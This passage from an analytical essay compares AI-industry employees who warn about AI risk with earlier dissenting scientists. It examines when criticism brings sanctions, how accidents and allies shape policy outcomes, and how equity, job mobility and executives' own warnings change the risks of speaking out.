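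Stronger criticism did not always bring heavier sanctions. Isidor Rabi and Enrico Fermi condemned the hydrogen bomb in harsher terms than Oppenheimer did, yet Rabi went on advising the government. Teller's colleagues shunned him for siding with the authorities, not for criticising them too strongly. Gebru's paper recommended planning and better documentation rather than a ban. An Anthropic employee who called for a decades-long moratorium said that speaking this way inside the company had done him little social harm.

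The claim is also circular if "accepted" just means "unpunished". A fairer test is whether senior people had already said something similar in public. By that standard, Evan Hubinger's estimate of the chance of extinction was accepted criticism, because Amodei had already given a similar one.

Sanctions may depend more on whose plans the criticism threatens. In Brown's survey, managers treated people who reported wrongdoing worse the more senior the accused was. Average treatment was about one point lower on a five-point scale for reports about senior managers than for reports about ordinary employees. This would explain why Gebru's fairly mild paper on a technology central to Google caused so much trouble. A vague wish for a global slowdown requires much less of any particular manager.

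### Do shocks and allies decide the result?

Most changes in public policy followed a shock, an influential ally or both. The campaign against the May-Johnson bill came after Hiroshima, and the 2014 funding pause came after a series of laboratory accidents. Gofman and Tamplin had no accident to cite, but Senator Muskie took up their question. In 2026, the pacing statement and Coxon's resignation both came after the break-in at Hugging Face. Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, credits the resignation with starting the new emphasis on AI reform, but also reports Sacks's suggestion that it was "orchestrated".

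Scientists approached officials themselves before both the recombinant DNA guidelines and the ban on funding mirror organisms, and no accident prompted either policy. Berg's committee asked the NIH to act, and the mirror-life group briefed several governments before publishing. Dissenters can therefore recruit allies instead of waiting for them, though this is easier for well-known scientists.

Shocks also make it harder to tell how much the dissenters contributed. An accident can lead employees to speak and politicians to act, even if the politicians ignore the employees. Separating the dissenters' effect from the accident's would require comparable accidents after which insiders said nothing, but insiders spoke out in all of these cases.

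Politicians also tend to respond in the way they already prefer. In mid-September 2026, *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate* (Hallas, 2026) described President Trump as largely dismissing concerns about AI as fearmongering, which put him at odds with industry leaders and Congress. When the voluntary accord was announced two weeks later, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

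The size of the request may matter as much as shocks or allies. Most of the strong links in the table involve steps one organisation could easily take by itself, such as dropping a small contract, changing its exit papers or commissioning a review. The scientists did not get international control of atomic energy in 1946 or international tools for pacing AI in 2026, both of which needed rival powers to cooperate.

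### How AI employees differ from earlier scientists

Being able to move to a rival employer does the most to reduce the risk of speaking out. The weapons scientists of 1945 had no rival employer to go to, whereas Jan Leike moved quickly from OpenAI to Anthropic. This option helps less when the criticism covers the whole industry, because someone who wants every frontier company to stop cannot easily go to work for another one. Coxon said he was leaving the industry altogether. Beri and Baker describe the AI industry as relatively close-knit, so a reputation for disloyalty could follow a person from one company to the next.

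Researchers with scarce skills are less likely to face long unemployment, but they have more to lose. Beri and Baker illustrate how lucrative these careers can be with Sam Altman's claim that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million.

Equity mostly makes speaking out riskier. None of the earlier scientists risked nearly as much money as Kokotajlo did. Equity also gives colleagues a financial reason to resent a warning, especially around a share sale. Huamani reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing for one when Coxon resigned. But a stock market listing can also make employees freer to speak. For example, OpenAI's threat to exclude a former employee from private share sales would have been much weaker if he could have sold his shares on an exchange. Employees who have already sold enough shares can afford to lose their jobs, which few junior scientists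 could in 1945.

Executives who describe the danger themselves make it safer for employees to do the same. Axios reported that after the Hugging Face break-in, Altman said on a podcast, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development". General Groves never gave the Manhattan Project's scientists this kind of protection. But the protection applies more to employees' statements about AI in general than to criticism of their company's actions. Stanciuc notes that Anthropic dropped one of its safety commitments in February 2026, a month after Amodei had warned of a serious challenge to civilisation. An employee who criticised that decision could not defend the criticism simply by quoting Amodei's warning.

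AI employees also have little public research money to lose. The Atomic Energy Commission could end Gofman's research by threatening his laboratory's budget, but no government agency can do the same to a safety team at OpenAI. The government can, however, put pressure on the company. Nolan reported that in the summer of 2026 the Trump administration's export controls forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of one of its models. Such pressure gives a company a new reason to worry when its researchers publicly describe its models as dangerous. Because private companies pay these researchers, few have a professorship to return to, unlike Gofman.
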